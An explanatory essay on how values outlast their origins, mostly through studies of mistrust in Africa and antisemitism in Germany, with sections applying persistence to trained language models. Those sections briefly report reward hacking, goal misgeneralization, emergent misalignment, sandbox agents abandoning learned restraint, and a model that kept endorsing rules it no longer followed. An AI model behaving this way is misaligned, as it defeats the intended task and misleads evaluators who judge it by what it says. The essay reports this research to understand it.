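# How values outlast the conditions that formed them, in human societies and in trained AI models

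## What it means for a value to outlast the conditions that formed it

Values and habits often persist after the circumstances that produced them end. *Culture and the Historical Process* (Nunn, 2012) reports that Africans whose ethnic groups lost many people to the slave trades trust others less today than Africans whose groups lost few. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after OpenAI retired a chatbot personality whose training had rewarded talk of goblins, its next model mentioned goblins even more often.

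A disposition is a stable tendency, in a person or a model, to act or judge in a certain way, whether or not a conscious motive lies behind it. A value is a disposition that ranks outcomes or conduct as better or worse across many situations, so honesty is a value, while a fondness for goblins is only a disposition. The formative conditions of a disposition are the circumstances, rewards or data under which its holder acquired it, and persistence is its survival after those conditions end. To understand a case, a researcher has to find out what stored the value, what kept it going, how fast it faded and what happened when someone tried to change it.

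Economists typically explain the persistence of human values by the time and effort it takes to work out the best action afresh in every situation. People instead rely on rules of thumb, which Nunn describes as gut feelings about, say, whether to trust others or whether women should work outside the home. Most of these rules come from the previous generation. Giuliano (2026), in *Sticky Traditions*, sets out the underlying model: some people put effort into finding out what works now, others copy what worked for their predecessors, and a population normally contains both. Copying is easier and usually works well enough. But people who copy a rule without learning the reasons for it may not notice when those reasons no longer apply.

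### Two things that look like persistence

Sometimes the old conditions have not really ended. People may distrust officials long after a corrupt regime has fallen because the new officials cheat them too. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, call this a "constant cause" and treat it as a distinctive rival explanation to any claim that the past left a legacy. Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, credit the term to Stinchcombe. In AI training, a constant cause would be an old reward still in use or old examples still in the data. The goblin habit may partly have a constant cause, since OpenAI had begun training the next model before it found what was causing the habit.

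In other cases the old conditions are gone, but new ones happen to reward the same behaviour. The American South has a "culture of honour", in which men defend their reputations with violence if necessary. One explanation is that it came from settlers from herding societies, where the state was weak and each man had to protect his own property. Grosjean, whose work both Nunn and Giuliano discuss, found that counties with more Scotch-Irish settlement before 1790 have higher homicide rates today, but only in the South. This is probably because law enforcement stayed weak there, so a readiness to fight remained useful even after people stopped depending on herding, whereas in the North it lost its use and died out.

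Present rewards can't be the full explanation, though. If they were, southerners of every ancestry would have adopted the same values under the same weak courts, and old settlement patterns would predict nothing. The evidence fits an inherited trait that survives only where it is still useful. But Nunn adds that the settlers' own culture may have helped produce the weak institutions.

To tell whether a value has outlasted the conditions that formed it, researchers need to compare groups that live under the same conditions now but have different histories. If two groups share the same laws, prices and schools but still differ in the way their ancestors did, neither leftover conditions nor new rewards can easily explain the difference, because both groups face the same ones. Economists often study the children of immigrants for this reason, since they grow up under one country's institutions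 with values from many others. A weakness of this method is that immigrants are not a typical sample of the people they left.

The same test is much cleaner with AI models, because a developer can give copies of one model different early training, then identical later training, and see what differences remain. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) did this and included a control copy whose early training was unrelated to the value being tested.

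When a value leaves its holders worse off, that is also good evidence that it has outlasted the conditions that formed it, since present rewards are then less likely to be sustaining it. Giuliano cites Atkin's study of Indians who moved to another state and kept buying the foods of home. Those foods were scarcer and more expensive there, and the migrants consumed 7% fewer calories than if they had adopted local tastes. This is a mismatch, in which a disposition that served its holders under the conditions that formed it harms them, or misses its purpose, under new ones. Values can also persist without mismatch, and many old values still benefit their holders.

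### How people pass values on

A human value lasts for centuries only if people keep passing it on. Giuliano distinguishes three ways this happens: children learn from parents (vertical transmission), people learn from peers (horizontal transmission), and people learn from teachers, leaders or other role models (oblique transmission).

Evidence that values pass from parent to child comes from the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin deported to Central Asia in 1944. Charnysh's *What Explains Cultural Transmission across Generations?* describes a survey by Lupu and Peisakhin of three generations in 300 Tatar families. They found correlations of 30 to 50% within families in attachment to the group, sense of victimhood and perception of threat. Families that talked about the deportation passed on more of these attitudes. These correlations don't prove that upbringing was the cause, because parents and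 children also share genes and often neighbourhoods.

Charnysh and Peisakhin isolated the influence of neighbours by studying Polish families who moved after the Second World War from territory that had passed to Ukraine to land that Poland had taken from Germany. The resettlement was so disorganised that families ended up largely by chance either in villages full of people from their own region or among strangers. The descendants of families who settled among their own are now considerably more religious and patriotic, and more likely to vote, than the descendants of the others. The families had come from places with similar politics, so the difference seems to come from the villages where they settled.

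Carlana's study of Italian middle schools that assigned pupils to teachers at random offers evidence on the oblique route. When a mathematics teacher's gender stereotypes were one standard deviation stronger, the gap between boys' and girls' scores widened by 0.03 standard deviations, a small effect from a single teacher. Role models can also work against a norm. Giuliano reports that meeting women who had majored in economics led more female students to study it.

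Whether a minority value survives depends partly on how teaching at home interacts with teaching outside it. In a model by Bisin and Verdier, parents weigh the effort of teaching a value against the benefit of having children who share it. If parents teach the value harder when their surroundings don't teach it, differences between groups persist. If teaching at home and teaching outside reinforce each other instead, the population gradually becomes more uniform.

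### How a language model acquires dispositions

A language model's dispositions lie in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that developers adjust in stages during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across vast amounts of text, which gives it fluency and broad knowledge, as *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) explains. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition, and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically one that mixes more specialised material, such as code or mathematics, with general text.

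Post-training then trains the model to behave as the developer wants, often on a dataset orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining text. Its two main forms are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so the released model keeps a disposition from pretraining only if every later stage leaves it in place.

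A new generation of models, in the sense that matters for persistence, is one trained partly on the outputs of earlier models, much as a new generation of people is raised by the previous one. OpenAI describes a loop in which reinforcement learning rewards a style, the model uses that style more in its answers, and some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning. The later model can therefore pick up a habit that nobody rewarded in it directly. Model generations are also short; OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in about six months.

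### How fast a difference fades

In the simplest model of fading, the same share of a difference, called the retention rate r, survives each step. A step may be a generation of people, a generation of AI models or a further stage of training. After n steps, the share left is r^n. The half-life h is the number of steps after which half of the original difference is left, so r^h = 0.5 and h = ln(0.5)/ln(r).

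Suppose two groups start 20 percentage points apart in how many of their members trust strangers. If half the gap survives each generation (r = 0.5), 6% of it remains after four generations, little more than one point. If r = 0.9, the gap takes about 6.6 generations to halve. After four generations 66% of it remains, or 13 points, and after twenty generations, about five centuries, roughly 12% remains. Small errors in r matter a great deal over such long spans. If r were 0.8 instead of 0.9, only about 1% of the gap would remain after twenty generations.

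Real differences need not follow this curve. Stuhler (2025), in *Multigenerational Inequality*, calls the belief that they must the "iterated regression fallacy". He studies income, education and wealth rather than values, but the argument applies to anything researchers measure imperfectly. Suppose parents pass on a hidden endowment, such as skill, with a correlation of 0.7 per generation, and income correlates with that endowment at 0.8. The correlation between parents' and children's incomes is then 0.8² × 0.7, or about 0.45. If the correlation shrank by a factor of 0.45 each generation, it would fall below 0.1 after three generations, but in this model it takes six. Luck in income lowers the correlation by the same factor, 0.8², however many generations apart the incomes are, while each additional generation multiplies it by only 0.7. Survey answers about trust are plausibly imperfect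 measures too, in which case the parent-child correlation in those answers would understate how long the underlying value lasts.

Decay also slows when a difference is passed down in more than one way. In another of Stuhler's examples, two endowments shape income, one with a retention rate of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The slow-fading one accounts for less than half of the resemblance between parents and children, but about four fifths of what is left after four generations. So the mechanism that best explains similarity between a parent and a child may not best explain similarity across a century. Grandparents may also influence grandchildren directly, though studies that account for both parents find much less evidence of this.

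For AI agents, the shape of the curve may depend on memory. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that first learn a rule of conduct from human rewards and then enter a "sandbox" where only finishing the task earns a reward. The model treats training as a kind of evolution, a comparison that other researchers dispute. An agent with finite memory loses a fixed fraction of its remaining restraint at every sandbox exposure. If the fraction is a tenth, restraint follows the r = 0.9 curve, and at least half of the copies break the rule within 7 exposures, however long the earlier training lasted. An agent with cumulative memory gives every past exposure equal weight, so undoing 1,000 exposures to good conduct takes about 1,000 exposures of the opposite kind, and no single half-life describes the process. The paper's experiments with small neural networks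 don't establish which kind of memory, if either, describes a deployed language model.

Some dispositions grow stronger as they are passed on, and a retention rate below one cannot describe them. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of small neural networks, in which each generation learned the meaning of an invented word from the previous one and taught it to the next. The networks learned one class of meanings, which linguists call monotone, slightly more easily than others. Over the generations, this bias compounded until the meanings were almost entirely monotone.

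### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend. Persistence matters to them because someone has to remove a harmful disposition that persists, and people can rely on a good one only if it lasts.

Harmful dispositions can arise without anyone wanting them. One source is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it later meets. After such a shift, a model may keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. This is called goal misgeneralization. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) gives the standard example of a game agent that reliably reaches a coin until the coin is moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from the more ordinary failure of losing the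 skills themselves. The difference matters because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one whose skills have failed.

Another source is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Later training doesn't always correct all of this behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work in which further fine-tuning repaired a model's behaviour in chat-like settings but not in other settings.

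Good dispositions can be fragile. The same paper cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that additional fine-tuning quickly erases what earlier fine-tuning taught, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. One proposed explanation, called elasticity, is that a fine-tuned model tends to move back towards its pretraining behaviour when developers train it further. Values instilled before fine-tuning can also be brittle. Baines and colleagues used 190 million tokens of midtraining to instil a preference for fair rules over profit. After fine-tuning on examples that fitted either motive, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13%. The altered model still endorsed the rules in conversation about as often as before, which should worry evaluators. The setting was a fictional shipping game, and the companies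 that build the largest models may do midtraining differently.

A lasting disposition may not prevent every lapse. In the cumulative-memory model of Brennan and colleagues, an agent with 100 exposures to good conduct needs another 100 in the sandbox before its usual behaviour reverses. But an evaluator who checks one decision per exposure will more likely than not have seen a violation by the twelfth sandbox exposure. Ten times as much good training delays that point only to the thirty-seventh. If many copies run at once and the evaluator checks them all, the number of exposures needed to reach that point is divided by roughly the square root of the number of copies.

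## Mistrust in Africa after the slave trades

For more than 400 years, traders shipped captives out of sub-Saharan Africa across the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. Armies and raiders took most of the early captives, but as the trade went on, people increasingly kidnapped, tricked and sold those around them. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Freetown, Sierra Leone, how they had become slaves. Kidnappers had seized just over 40% of them and armies just under 25%. Relatives or friends had sold almost 20%, and courts had sentenced 16%. Capturing others also gave people some protection, because they could exchange captives for guns.

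Mistrust was a sensible rule of thumb in those conditions. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) tested whether mistrust survives among the descendants of the people most exposed to the trade, about a century after it ended.

### Measuring exposure and trust

Their data on trust come from the 2005 Afrobarometer, which surveyed random samples of adults in 17 sub-Saharan countries. Interviewers asked how much people trusted their relatives, their neighbours, their local council, members of their own ethnic group and members of other groups. Answers ran from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). Of the 21,702 usable respondents, the main estimates use about 20,000, from 185 ethnic groups. The survey did not cover Angola or the Democratic Republic of Congo, although slave traders took a great many people from that region.

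No document records how many people each ethnic group lost, so Nunn and Wantchekon estimated it. They began with the number of slaves shipped from each present-day country, which Nunn had compiled earlier. They divided each country's total among ethnic groups, using historical records that give the ethnic identity of 80,656 people in the Atlantic trade and 21,048 in the Indian Ocean trade. They used a map of ethnic homelands by the anthropologist George Murdock to match old names to the groups in the survey. Finally, they divided each group's losses by the area of its homeland and took the logarithm of the result, so that a few heavily raided groups would not dominate the results.

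Among people in the same country, those from more heavily raided groups reported less trust on all five questions. The comparison controlled for age, sex, education, occupation, religion, living conditions and the ethnic mix of the district. One standard deviation more exposure to the slave trades was associated with 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations less trust. The link was strongest for trust in neighbours, where the difference was about 0.15 points on the four-point scale.

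The effect is modest. Within countries, all the measured characteristics, including exposure to the slave trades, explained 5.4% of the variation in trust in neighbours. Exposure accounted for 16% to 27% of that, or roughly 1% of the total variation. So the slave trades may help explain average differences between groups, but a person's ethnic history is a very weak predictor of how trusting that person is.

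### Distance from the coast

The causation could also run the other way. Groups whose members already mistrusted one another may have sold more of each other into slavery and stayed mistrustful afterward. Colonial rule is another possible cause, since it came after the slave trade and may have been harshest on the same groups.

Nunn and Wantchekon added controls for malaria, cities that existed in 1400, precolonial political organisation, colonial railways, European explorers and missions. The estimate for neighbours grew from 0.16 to 0.20, on a somewhat smaller sample. They also calculated that, to produce the whole result, unmeasured differences between groups would have to matter between 2.6 and 11.5 times as much as the measured ones, depending on the question and the controls. The median was about four.

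The study's main causal test uses distance from the coast as an instrument. This requires that distance affected how heavily slavers raided a group but had no other effect on how much its descendants trust people. Merchants bought slaves at the coast and raiding spread inland from there, so groups far from the sea lost fewer people. The estimate for trust in neighbours was 0.25 using only the variation in exposure that distance predicts, and 0.20 without the instrument. The difference was well within the margin of error.

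Using distance from the coast as an instrument assumes that it affects trust only through the slave trade, and this assumption is the method's weak point. Living near the sea might also influence trust through fishing, contact with Europeans, or distance from the old trade routes across the Sahara. Nunn and Wantchekon controlled for all of these, and the result held. They also argue that the coast would not have made groups richer or more open before the slave trade, because most of the region had no overseas trade until then.

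They also checked whether people near the coast are less trusting in places without this history. Distance from the coast was unrelated to trust in local government in ten Asian countries, and to trust in compatriots in a sample from Chile, Britain, Norway and Sweden. Among Nigerians who answered the same survey as the Europeans, people nearer the coast were less trusting, as elsewhere in Africa. These results make it unlikely that living near the coast lowers trust everywhere. They are weaker evidence against a cause specific to African coasts, such as the way colonial ports developed, because Sweden had nothing comparable.

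### Values people carry and institutions that stay put

If the slave trade wrecked courts and local government, people in the affected areas may mistrust others today because others really do cheat them. Their mistrust would then have a constant cause, weak institutions, rather than being an inherited value. To separate the two explanations, Nunn and Wantchekon used the fact that people who move keep their beliefs but leave their old institutions behind.

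They gave each respondent two exposure scores, one for the slaves taken from the respondent's ethnic group and one for the slaves taken from the place where the respondent now lives. For the second, they used the losses of the group that historically lived there. The two scores are the same for people who live in their ancestral homeland, so these people can't help to separate the explanations. But the scores differ for 45% of respondents. For example, a woman from a heavily raided group might live in a lightly raided district, next door to a man whose group was rarely raided. Both deal with the same police and council. If people like her are consistently less trusting than people like him, the local institutions can't be the reason.

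With both scores in the same regression, each estimate shows how much trust falls as one score rises and the other stays fixed:

| Trust in | Slaves taken from own ethnic group | Slaves taken from current place of residence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | −0.155 | −0.045 | 3.4 |
| Neighbours | −0.182 | −0.045 | 4.0 |
| Local council | −0.100 | −0.045 | 2.2 |
| Own ethnic group | −0.169 | −0.043 | 3.9 |
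| Other ethnic groups | −0.090 | −0.047 | 1.9 |

Both scores mattered, but the history of a person's group mattered about two to four times as much as the history of the place.

Institutions play a larger part in some kinds of trust than in others. When Nunn and Wantchekon controlled for whether respondents thought their councillors were corrupt, did their jobs well and listened, the link between slave exports and mistrust of the council fell by almost half. The remaining link may understate inherited mistrust, since mistrustful people probably judge the same councillors more harshly. Respondents also trusted people from other ethnic groups less when the ones living nearby came from heavily raided groups, so some of today's mistrust may be a fair judgement of how other people behave.

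The comparison also covers only people who have moved, who more often live in towns and among other ethnic groups. A district's past slave exports may be a poor measure of its present institutions, so the comparison could understate the importance of place. And the mistrust people carry with them may not be something their parents taught them. Nunn and Wantchekon could not rule out that slavers captured more of the trusting people, leaving a population that was less trusting by temperament.

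### The trust trap

A survey from a single year can't show whether mistrust is fading, or how fast. If 80% of the gap in trust survived each generation, 41% would be left four generations after the trade ended, and the present gap of 0.15 points would have started at about 0.37. A gap that large is quite believable after four centuries of raiding. But Nunn and Wantchekon also consider a different explanation, in which the affected groups stay mistrustful and the gap won't close by itself.

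*Social Capital as Good Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2007) models how mistrust could persist. In the model, people who mistrust strangers do not trade with them, so they never gather the evidence that would correct this belief, and they pass it on to their children.

In their numerical example, each adult has two chances in life to invest money with a stranger. A trustworthy stranger returns 1.5 times the money, and a cheat returns a tenth of it. Society is either honest, with 80% of people trustworthy, or dishonest, with 10% trustworthy. An investment of 1 therefore returns an average of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.22 in an honest society and 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.24 in a dishonest one. Nobody knows at first which kind of society they live in, and the only way to find out is to invest.

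Let p be the probability that a person assigns to living in an honest society. If society is honest, the person gains 0.22 on the first investment, learns that society is honest, and gains another 0.22 on the second. If it is dishonest, the person loses 0.76 once and stops investing. The expected gain is 0.44p − 0.76(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.63. A person who puts p at 0.5 will not invest, even if society is honest. Parents in the model worry about their children's early losses but don't count the value of what the children would learn, so they teach trust only if their own p is at least 0.78.

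A temporary change can have a permanent effect here. Suppose a trade boom raises the return from a trustworthy partner to 2.2. People who think a partner has even odds of being trustworthy now expect to gain, so they invest and discover that most others are honest. When the boom ends and the return falls back to 1.5, they keep investing because they now know they can still expect to gain, and they teach their children to do the same.

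Guiso and colleagues wanted to explain why trust is still higher in northern Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages, but their numerical example also applies to a shock that destroys trust. Suppose slaving makes an honest society dishonest for several generations. Adults who trust strangers suffer for it, and they teach their children that the chance of living in an honest society is only 20%. Then slaving ends, and 80% of people are trustworthy again. With p at 0.2, the expected gain from investing is 0.09 − 0.61, a loss of about half the money. The next generation therefore doesn't invest, doesn't learn that most people are now trustworthy, and passes on the same 20%, so the belief has a retention rate of 1 and no half-life.

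In a more realistic version, Guiso and colleagues simulated 40 generations in which each investor learned only from the outcome of a single deal. At a return of 1.5, nobody invested. When they raised the return to 2 for ten generations and then lowered it, almost every family line kept investing permanently. After a boom of only three generations, 19% of family lines eventually stopped investing. The size of the boom mattered more than its length. When the return rose only to 1.6 for twenty generations, 36% of family lines stayed out permanently.

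The trap depends on the assumption that people who don't invest learn nothing. Guiso and colleagues concede that it would disappear if people could make many tiny trades, but reply that cheats may behave well when little is at stake, and that people rarely get to repeat big decisions such as whom to marry. As indirect support, they report that trust rises with age almost twice as steeply in high-trust countries as in low-trust ones. This fits their model, in which mistrustful people learn less from experience. But their survey compared young and old people at the same time, so the pattern may reflect differences between generations rather than changes as people age.

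The trap also only partly fits the African findings. It works best for mistrust of strangers, whom people can avoid. Hardly anyone can avoid their relatives, yet Nunn and Wantchekon found almost as strong an effect on trust in relatives as on trust in neighbours. If that effect is real, something else must sustain the mistrust of relatives.

### Mistrust of medicine in Central Africa

People who refuse medical treatment also miss the evidence that it has become safe. Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments sent teams to treat sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by the tsetse fly, in Cameroon and in what are now Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. The teams forced millions of people to be examined and injected. The drugs were of doubtful value and could cause blindness, gangrene and death. The teams also reused dirty needles, which may have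 spread other diseases. This was many villagers' first experience of modern medicine.

Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, used military archives to work out how often the teams visited each area, then looked at recent health surveys. In areas the teams had visited for 15 years, which was the average, the share of nine standard vaccines that young children had received was 5.8 percentage points lower. Children overall had received only about half of the nine. People in these areas were also 5.4 percentage points more likely to refuse a free blood test for anaemia or HIV, a large difference given that only 4.8% of the whole sample refused.

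The teams may have chosen areas that were already different, so Lowes and Montero also used the soil's suitability for cassava relative to millet, a more traditional crop, as an instrument. People soak cassava in water to remove its cyanide, which exposes them to tsetse flies, and colonial doctors had noticed more sleeping sickness where people grew it. With this instrument, the estimated effects of 15 years of visits rose to 12.5 points for vaccines and 8.2 for refused tests.

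They could test their instrument on a much nearer comparison area than Nunn and Wantchekon could. Britain ruled part of Cameroon and ran no such campaigns there. Within 50 kilometres of the old colonial border, soil suited to cassava predicted low vaccination rates and refusal of tests only on the formerly French side. Both sides now belong to the same country, so neither a direct effect of the soil nor today's national institutions is likely to explain the difference.

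The mistrust is also narrow. In Cameroon and Gabon, where survey data were available, people from heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, the police and local government as much as other people did. Across the region, the World Bank rated its health projects as less successful in these areas, but not its other projects. The slave trade, in which friends and relatives could be the danger, was associated with mistrust of almost everyone. In both cases people seem to have inherited mistrust of roughly the kind of person or institution that did the harm.

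Refusing injections was a reasonable response to the colonial campaigns, but refusing vaccines today leaves children open to preventable disease. This is a clear case of mismatch if present-day clinics deserve more trust than the campaigns did. Lowes and Montero found that people in areas the campaigns visited heavily had no more difficulty reaching a clinic, though that doesn't show that the clinics are equally good. In Cameroon, the exposure of a person's own ethnic group to the campaigns predicted refusal, and so did the exposure of other groups living nearby, so families don't seem to be the only source of the mistrust.

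In an article by the American Economic Association, Lowes suggested that health campaigns need the support of trusted local leaders. Who delivers the treatment may matter too. Lowes and Montero cite an experiment by Alsan, Garrick and Graziani in which Black men were more likely to accept a flu vaccine from a Black doctor than from a white one.

### When neighbouring places resemble one another

The economist Morgan Kelly has raised the most serious challenge to this kind of research. Neighbouring places tend to be alike in climate, religion, wealth and much else, whether or not a particular historical event affected them. If slavers raided one corner of a continent heavily and people there are mistrustful for some other reason, a standard analysis will count every town there as separate evidence of a link between the two.

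Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show the problem with invented data. They scattered 250 towns across a square and generated two unrelated random maps, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". On each map, nearby towns had similar values. They ran the usual test for a link between the two maps. A sound test would find a significant link about 5% of the time, but this one found a link in 38% of their simulations. In 8%, the t-statistic was above 4, which researchers normally take as overwhelming evidence. Nearby towns were so alike that, for estimating an average, the 250 towns provided about as much information as 12 independent ones.

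Kelly had raised the problem several years earlier in *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), which replaced the historical variable in each of 27 studies from leading journals with random maps of this kind. In most of the studies, the random maps often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. In a later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly added simple controls for geographical trends to 25 studies, and their estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

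Nunn and Wantchekon had anticipated part of this objection. They recalculated their margins of error with a method that allows for similarity between nearby places, and the margins barely changed. Timothy Conley, now Kelly's co-author, invented that method. Conley and Kelly's simulations show that it helps but still produces too many false positives when the similarity extends over long distances.

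Conley and Kelly now recommend a much stricter procedure. It removes broad geographical patterns with a flexible surface fitted to latitude and longitude, then sorts the data into a few large regions, usually four, and treats only the regions as independent. Of the 30 well-known results they tested this way, only two remained significant at the 5% level. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* appeared in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025.

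The slave-trade result was one of the 30. It easily survived a simple control for geographical trends, but it was no longer statistically significant under the full procedure. The p-value was 0.58, which means that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong more than half the time. The p-value was also high (0.74) without the correction for similar neighbours, so the estimate itself had probably shrunk towards zero, not just become less certain.

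However, Conley and Kelly also added separate controls in the same test for the Fon, Yoruba and Ibo, three West African peoples who lost very large numbers to the Atlantic trade. One reason to add them is that a finding about Africa should not depend on three neighbouring peoples, who may be mistrustful for other reasons. But the controls may also discard some of the best evidence, because an effect should be easiest to see in the most heavily raided groups. Since Conley and Kelly made both changes at once, we can't tell from this test which one made the result vanish.

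Conley and Kelly stress that they did not set out to disprove individual studies. An insignificant result means that researchers can't distinguish an effect from geographical noise, and a real effect may still exist. They also retested only the basic link between slave exports and trust in neighbours, not the comparison between people's ancestry and where they live now. That comparison is less vulnerable to geographical noise, because people who move end up among neighbours with different histories. It is still somewhat vulnerable, because ethnic groups with adjoining homelands may share customs unrelated to slavery.

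Jaime Sevilla reanalysed seven persistence papers, including this one, and reached the milder conclusion in *Persistence* that together they provide "moderate evidence" of long-term causal effects that pass through parentage. Roughly averaged across the papers, a difference of one standard deviation in the past was associated with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations today. In the analyses designed to isolate cause and effect, the figure was only 0.11.

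Sevilla calculated that researchers would have had to try about 57 million different analyses to find so significant a link between the slave trade and trust by luck. Selective reporting is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation uses the original margin of error, so it doesn't answer Kelly's objection. Sevilla also found signs that neighbouring places were distorting the result, and rated the evidence as moderate for that reason.

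The best-rated paper in the review, on the medieval Church and modern psychology, shows how much the choice of test matters. Sevilla called its evidence for a lasting correlation strong and found no sign of leftover similarity between neighbours. But a related result from the same paper lost its statistical significance when Conley and Kelly removed broad geographical patterns. A check for leftover similarity between neighbours can miss a trend that runs across a whole continent.

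Neither review tested the colonial medicine study, but it also relies on maps, so the same objection could apply to its main estimates. The objection is weaker against its comparison across the old Cameroon border, because a broad regional pattern would not normally stop at a line that two colonial powers drew.

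## German attitudes after pogroms, dictatorship and division

Germany offers better evidence than Africa on how fast attitudes fade, because historians can date several episodes that shaped or revealed them. Many towns massacred their Jews between 1348 and 1350. The Nazis controlled the schools from 1933 to 1945. Then a communist state ruled the east until 1990, while the west had a market economy. Researchers have followed the resulting differences over centuries, single lifetimes and a few decades.

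### Towns that attacked Jews during the Black Death

When the plague reached central Europe, a rumour spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. People in many towns murdered the Jewish residents, but Jews in other towns nearby were left unharmed. The authorities in Aachen received a letter from Brussels urging them to guard against poisoning, but there is no record of violence in their town.

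*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compares 325 German towns that had Jewish residents both in the fourteenth century and between the world wars. During the plague, residents of 235 of these towns attacked Jews. Voigtländer and Voth treat the attacks as a sign of existing hatred rather than its origin, because these towns had seen about one and a half times as many attacks before the plague as the others. They then looked for antisemitism in the 1920s and 1930s, after many Germans had blamed Jews for defeat in the First World War.

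| Measure | Towns without a plague-era attack | Towns with one |
|---|---|---|
| Violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 1.1% of towns | 8.2% of towns |
| Vote for the DVFP, an antisemitic party, in 1924 | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Vote for the Nazi Party in 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper, per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in November 1938 | 79.1% of towns | 93.8% of towns |
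| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |

The first row has the most striking ratio but the least data behind it. Only one of the 88 towns without a medieval attack had an attack in the 1920s, against 19 of the other 232. An attack in one more of those 88 towns would have cut the ratio from about seven to under four. Most towns where Jews were killed in the fourteenth century had no attack in the 1920s. When Voigtländer and Voth combined all six measures into one index, towns with a medieval attack scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, a moderate difference.

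To rule out regional explanations, "Persecution Perpetuated" also compared each town with the two nearest towns with the opposite medieval history, typically about 20 miles away, and the results held. In 1928 the Nazis won 8.1% of the vote in Wertheim, which had attacked its Jews during the plague, and 1.6% in Königheim, six miles away, which had not. Kelly's objection that neighbouring places resemble one another applies less to these comparisons, because two towns so close together usually share any broad regional pattern.

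A constant cause is also unlikely. Attacks during the plague were more common in self-governing cities and market towns, where Jews may have played a larger part in business. If commercial rivalry had kept the hatred going, these features should also have predicted antisemitism in the 1920s, but they didn't. For long periods there was hardly anyone to compete with, since Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. Their absence may even have helped the hatred last because, as in the trust trap, people who never dealt with Jews had little chance to learn that the stories about them were false.

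The difference also seems to concern Jews in particular, not right-wing politics in general. In 1922 the nationalist DNVP expelled several of its loudest antisemites and split. The new party, the DVFP, had a similar programme but was much more hostile to Jews. In 1924 the DNVP did 2.7 percentage points worse in towns with a medieval attack, while the DVFP did about 1.5 points better, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. The Communists did about equally well in both kinds of town. Voigtländer and Voth concede that they can't distinguish antisemitism from a dislike of all minorities, because Jews were the largest minority in both periods.

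Medieval history predicted the Nazi vote only while the party was small. In 1930, when the party won about five times as many votes as in 1928, the gap between the two kinds of town was still about 1.4 points but was no longer statistically significant. By 1933 it had disappeared. The party had toned down its antisemitism after 1928 to attract middle-class voters, and many of its new supporters were probably protesting about the economy. Inherited local hatred therefore helps explain where the Nazis found early support, but not their later mass following.

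### Trading cities and growing cities

There was essentially no link between medieval and modern antisemitism in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a network of northern ports and towns that lived by long-distance trade. The Hanseatic cities that had murdered their Jews during the plague were no more antisemitic by the 1920s than places that had not. The link was also weaker in southern cities with signs of openness to trade, such as a market charter or a navigable river, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750.

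Trade could have had this effect in two ways. Merchants who depend on foreigners lose business if they mistreat outsiders, so parents in trading cities had a practical reason not to teach their children hatred. Trade also brought prosperity and newcomers, who had not inherited the local attitude.

In the southern cities, migration explains the weaker link between medieval and later antisemitism better than tolerance learned through trade. Southern cities open to trade were on average no less antisemitic than others in the region, although they should have been if trade had taught people tolerance. But their medieval history was a weaker predictor of attitudes in the 1920s, as one would expect if many residents' ancestors had come from elsewhere. When Voigtländer and Voth considered population growth and industrialisation together, only population growth weakened the link. This also supports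 the migration explanation, because cities grew mainly through migration. Hanseatic cities, however, were less antisemitic than the rest, so the commercial motive for tolerance may have mattered there.

By contrast, towns in rugged country or far from a larger city did not clearly preserve the old pattern better than others. Remoteness may have made little difference because most German towns already took in few outsiders. Before 1820, permanent newcomers made up only about 2% of a typical town's population per generation.

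### How much each generation would have had to keep

Under the retention formula, a gap between towns can last this long only if each generation retains nearly all of it. Between 1350 and 1920 there were about 19 generations of 30 years. Nobody measured medieval opinion, so the size of the original gap is a guess. Suppose that in 1350 the towns that attacked their Jews were one standard deviation more antisemitic than the others, and that 0.3 standard deviations remained in the 1920s. The retention rate must then have been 0.3^(1/19), or about 0.94, which gives a half-life of 11 generations, or more than three centuries. Doubling the original gap lowers the required rate only to about 0.90. At a rate of 0.5, the top of the range of correlations that Lupu and Peisakhin found within Crimean Tatar families, two millionths of the gap would have been left.

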